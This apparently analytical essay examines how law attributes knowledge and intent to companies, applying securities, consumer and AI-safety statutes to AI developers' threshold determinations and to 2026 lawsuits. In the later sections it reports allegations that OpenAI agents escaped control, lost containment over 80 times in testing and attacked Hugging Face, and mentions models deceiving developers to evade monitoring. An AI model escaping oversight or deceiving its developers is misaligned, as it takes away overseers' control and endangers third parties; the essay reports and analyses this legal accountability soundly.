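In 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash at a time, using several cheques that were each for less. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the Bank of New England didn't report these. It argued that no employee had known enough to be guilty.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved a jury instruction to add up what a bank's employees knew. The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape a duty by doing so.

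This collective knowledge is like that of the ship's crew Hutchins describes, whose members together know the ship's speed and heading. If a threshold has several conditions, a company could know that all of them hold even if nobody there had put the facts together. For example, one team might know that progress has doubled, a second that AI caused much of the speed-up, and a third that more acceleration is likely.

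As well as pooled knowledge, prosecutors had to prove that the bank had broken the rule wilfully. The jury could infer this from flagrant indifference to its duties. A bank that had organised itself carefully and still missed a withdrawal would have had a much better defence.

Courts are far more reluctant to pool employees' knowledge when a company is accused of fraud. Suppose a red-teamer at the invented company knows about the 14 break-ins but not about the verdict, while a press officer knows that customers will read "not crossed" but has never heard of the break-ins. Together they have enough information to see that the company is about to mislead its customers. But neither intends to deceive anyone, and combining their knowledge doesn't create that intent.

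In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned similarly in a case against the contractor SAIC, which the government accused of hiding conflicts of interest. The court held that the government could not combine what innocent employees separately knew to prove that a claim was knowingly false.

### Whose guilty mind counts in a fraud case?

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud in the United States must prove scienter, the guilty state of mind that separates fraud from a mistake. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), investors said that Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, had exaggerated demand. The Supreme Court held that such a suit can proceed only if the investors allege facts that make guilt at least as likely an explanation as innocence.

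The Supreme Court didn't settle whose state of mind counts as the company's. When the case went back to the appeals court in Chicago, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors wouldn't need to name the guilty executive, because somebody senior enough to approve such an announcement must have known that it was false. But Posner refused to treat a company as guilty if all the employees involved were innocent, because in a large organisation a false statement can easily result from a series of honest mistakes.

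Appeals courts in other parts of the country draw the circle differently:

- The Fifth Circuit looks mainly at the officials who made, issued or approved the statement, or supplied information for it.
- The Sixth Circuit also includes senior managers who recklessly ignored or tolerated it afterwards.
- The Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, usually looks for a guilty individual, but has left room for statements as dramatically false as the one in Posner's example.
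- The Second Circuit allows for such cases too, but in 2020 it rejected a claim about surgical gowns. Some employees allegedly knew that the gowns had failed tests, but the investors had not connected those employees to the company's public statements.

The gown case closely resembles the lost red-team result. The invented company would probably not have scienter, because the officer who signed the verdict was sincere. That could change if the head of the red team had helped write the verdict and deliberately left out Tuesday's result.

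Posner's shortcut will rarely help with capability thresholds, because honest people can disagree about whether a speed-up of 1.97 counts as a doubling, whereas everyone at a car company knows the difference between a million sales and none.

Fraud law is closer to Lackey's view than to joint acceptance, because courts look for individual people who knew the truth. In 2009, in a real case like Lackey's tobacco example, the appeals court in Washington upheld a ruling that Philip Morris and other cigarette makers had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking, even though their official position was that smoking was harmless. The court doubted that a company could have a collective intent to deceive, but it didn't have to decide, because there was enough evidence about individual executives.

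### A mind made of systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant thinks courts spend too much effort looking for a guilty person. Under her theory of systems intentionality, which resembles functionalism, a company's policies and usual practices show what it intends and knows. If a shop spends five years using checkout software that adds a hidden charge to every bill, we don't need to find the programmer to conclude that the shop meant to take the money.

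The High Court of Australia's case *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) suits this theory well. A training college received government loan money for each student it enrolled, and the students owed the debt. The college used to phone new recruits to check that they wanted the course, and it used to withdraw inactive students before they became liable for the fees. When enrolments fell, it dropped both safeguards. It then signed up many people who never took part in their courses and were left with large debts.

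The High Court unanimously upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably. The college had removed safeguards that it knew protected people from this risk, and it did so to make money. In one of several separate judgments, Justice Michelle Gordon drew on Bant's approach. The case supports the theory, but it concerned one Australian consumer law and didn't replace the older rules everywhere.

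An AI company's testing procedures could be evidence of the same kind. If the invented company lost one result by accident, its procedures would show carelessness at most. If it had arranged for good results to reach the officer at once and for bad ones to stay in a database until after launch, a judge following Bant could conclude that the company meant to keep her ignorant, even if nobody could identify who designed the arrangement. The theory works less well for a single decision that isn't part of a pattern.

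### What "we believe" tells an investor

Companies often put "we believe" before a risky claim, and in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court explained when such a statement can mislead. Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, had said in the registration statement for a share sale that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug companies, and investors said the claim about its contracts had been false.

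The Court held that an honest opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But anyone who states an opinion also states as fact that they hold it. The opinion may contain other factual claims, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the sharpest on sale because they use its patented technology. A sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

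Suppose an AI company writes in a registration statement, "We believe that none of our models has crossed our threshold for automated research." A court would have to consider several questions.

The legal analysis would begin with whether the company believed what it said. *Omnicare* gives little guidance on whose belief counts as the company's, because the investors in that case had not accused the company of insincerity. Suppose a company says it believes its model has not crossed the threshold. If two officers made that determination and both privately thought the model had crossed it, the statement would almost certainly be false. If both officers were sincere but most of the researchers disagreed, the statement probably wouldn't be false.

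Next, the court would look for factual claims within the opinion. If the sentence continued "because they failed our tests for replacing a researcher", and the models had passed those tests, the added claim would be false even if the officers were sincere.

A court would then ask what an investor would assume about the company's grounds for its stated belief. The Supreme Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. A similar case would be an AI company that says it believes its model has not met the threshold when it has run no relevant tests, or when its outside evaluator has told it that the model has. Investors would expect the company to disclose either fact.

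They wouldn't expect to hear about every doubt. The Court said that a company needn't mention a junior lawyer's disagreement when more senior lawyers had approved its position. Similarly, a company usually wouldn't need to mention one engineer's worries, but it might need to mention a written objection from the head of testing.

Finally, the court would read the sentence in context and ask whether any omission would matter to investors. A company that says "we believe, although our tests are no longer very informative" promises much less than one that says "we believe". But a hedge doesn't help if it hides a known fact, so a company can't safely warn that its tests might be unreliable when it has already found that they are.

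This kind of claim comes from section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, and it doesn't depend on the issuer's scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. Investors who sue for ordinary securities fraud do have to prove scienter. Section 11 applies to a registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so a company can correct earlier drafts.

The same questions apply to a company that says it *has* crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did on 10 November. An exaggerated claim about AI can mislead investors as easily as a reassuring one. A determination based on an expectation is partly a forecast, and the 1995 law that protects many corporate forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Investors could reasonably assume that a company making such a determination had done serious forecasting that pointed to a doubling. METR's description of the forecasts and data it saw at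 Anthropic is some evidence that the company had done such forecasting, and nothing public shows that its determination was insincere.

### Laws that use a company's own thresholds

California turned part of the voluntary system of safety frameworks into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

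A company therefore helps to write the law that applies to it. Suppose its framework requires extra security once a particular officer determines that a model has crossed a threshold. If she makes that determination and the company does nothing, it has broken the law as well as its promise. But the duty to add security may never begin if she never makes the determination.

A company's framework under California's SB 53 can be separate from its best-known safety policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

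SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the statement must meet both conditions. The invented safety officer acted in good faith, but her company would also have to show that it was reasonable to publish a verdict without asking for the latest results. A company that published a false verdict it didn't believe would fail the good-faith condition, even if it had excellent evidence for the verdict.

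The legislature added this exception late. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists it among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

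New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

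The bill that New York's legislature originally passed started those 72 hours when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Hochul's announcement described the time as running from when the developer *determines* that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, a company that has already learned the facts can delay the start of the 72 hours by holding another meeting before it makes a determination, while under the original bill the time would already be running.

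The European Union relies less on what a company thinks of its model. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but it must still notify the Commission. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they will often know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

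These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. If a provider breaks the rules intentionally *or negligently*, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, gives a company's judgement a larger role. It is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories define tiers of risk based on what their models can do, estimate when those models will reach the next tier, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, so a company that thinks its model is probably just below a tier can't simply treat it as safe.

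### What the lawsuits say the companies knew

In November 2026, two lawsuits in San Francisco accused AI companies of knowing that their technology was dangerous. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the defendants "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". That allegation doesn't depend on whether any model has crossed a company's own threshold.

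Much of the evidence for this knowledge consists of statements by chief executives. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman published the post about ten months before OpenAI existed, so it can't have expressed the company's view at the time. Imputation could still help the nonprofits, since a chief executive still knows what he knew before taking the job. But Amodei's estimate shows at most that he knew of a serious risk, not that he knew a disaster would happen.

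The nonprofits also quote Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim they weren't told of the risk. Here the nonprofits use the warning to argue that the company knew about the danger and carried on.

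Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of testing models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. He also says OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

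The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign requires having noticed it, but a company can miss one because nobody was looking. By alleging that OpenAI did one or the other, the state avoids having to choose before it has seen the company's internal records.

California may not need to prove knowledge for every claim against OpenAI. Its unfair competition law generally applies to business practices whether or not the company meant any harm, though a judge can consider whether a violation was wilful when setting penalties. The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation, according to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Knowledge could matter more for the state's claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance. In a 2017 lead paint case, a California appeals court required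 proof that manufacturers had promoted the paint for use inside homes while actually knowing it was hazardous. The court allowed the state to prove this with circumstantial evidence.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" by OpenAI to address the problem since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports. His response addresses the accusation of secrecy more directly than the accusation about what OpenAI knew before the attack.

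Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If Florida can show that those warnings reached Altman or other senior people, it won't need a theory of collective knowledge.

### Does it pay not to look?

A rule that punishes companies only for what they know can reward them for not finding out. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. A test would show whether it has, and if so, the company would have to spend 30 on safeguards. If the company tests, it can expect to spend 0.2 × 30 = 6. If it doesn't test, it can expect to spend nothing under this rule.

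Now suppose the law also imposes a penalty of 100 on a company that should have known. If regulators catch half of such companies, not testing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 × 0.5 = 10, so testing saves the company money. With these numbers, it would do so whenever the chance of getting caught was above 30%.

The oldest legal answer is wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a case about a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. Under that test, defendants are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

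An AI company that cancelled a test because its staff were fairly sure the model would fail could meet this definition. The company with a 20% suspicion probably wouldn't, since 20% isn't a high probability. Nor would one that had never thought about the danger. A court would also still have to decide whose suspicions count as the company's.

Laws can avoid some of this by using a standard based on what a company *ought* to have known. The New Zealand rule in *Meridian* did this, and the EU does it when it fines negligent providers. SB 53's good-faith exception works similarly, because a company that avoided an obvious test would struggle to show that its reassuring statement was reasonable.

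Another solution is to require companies to look for risks. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess their models against their thresholds and to follow that description. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks. Company law adds a duty for directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system to monitor food safety, which was central to the business. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and model safety is at least as central to their businesses.

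A duty to test doesn't guarantee a good test, especially when the company designs it. Employees who know where the weak points are can help. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but the legislature removed contractors from that protection before passing the bill.

A company can avoid penalties for false statements by saying less. Commenters on the post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued about whether the law would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. One reply was that the penalty does more good than harm as long as companies must also publish reasonably detailed information. Saying nothing would then also be a violation. SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, but it allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security. A company that redacts a summary must describe the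 kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The reporting deadline is a weaker point in the law. SB 53 gives a company 15 days from when it discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models closely has to report sooner than one that waits for victims to tell it. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. By that account, even if SB 53 had covered the attack, the 15 days would have started only then.
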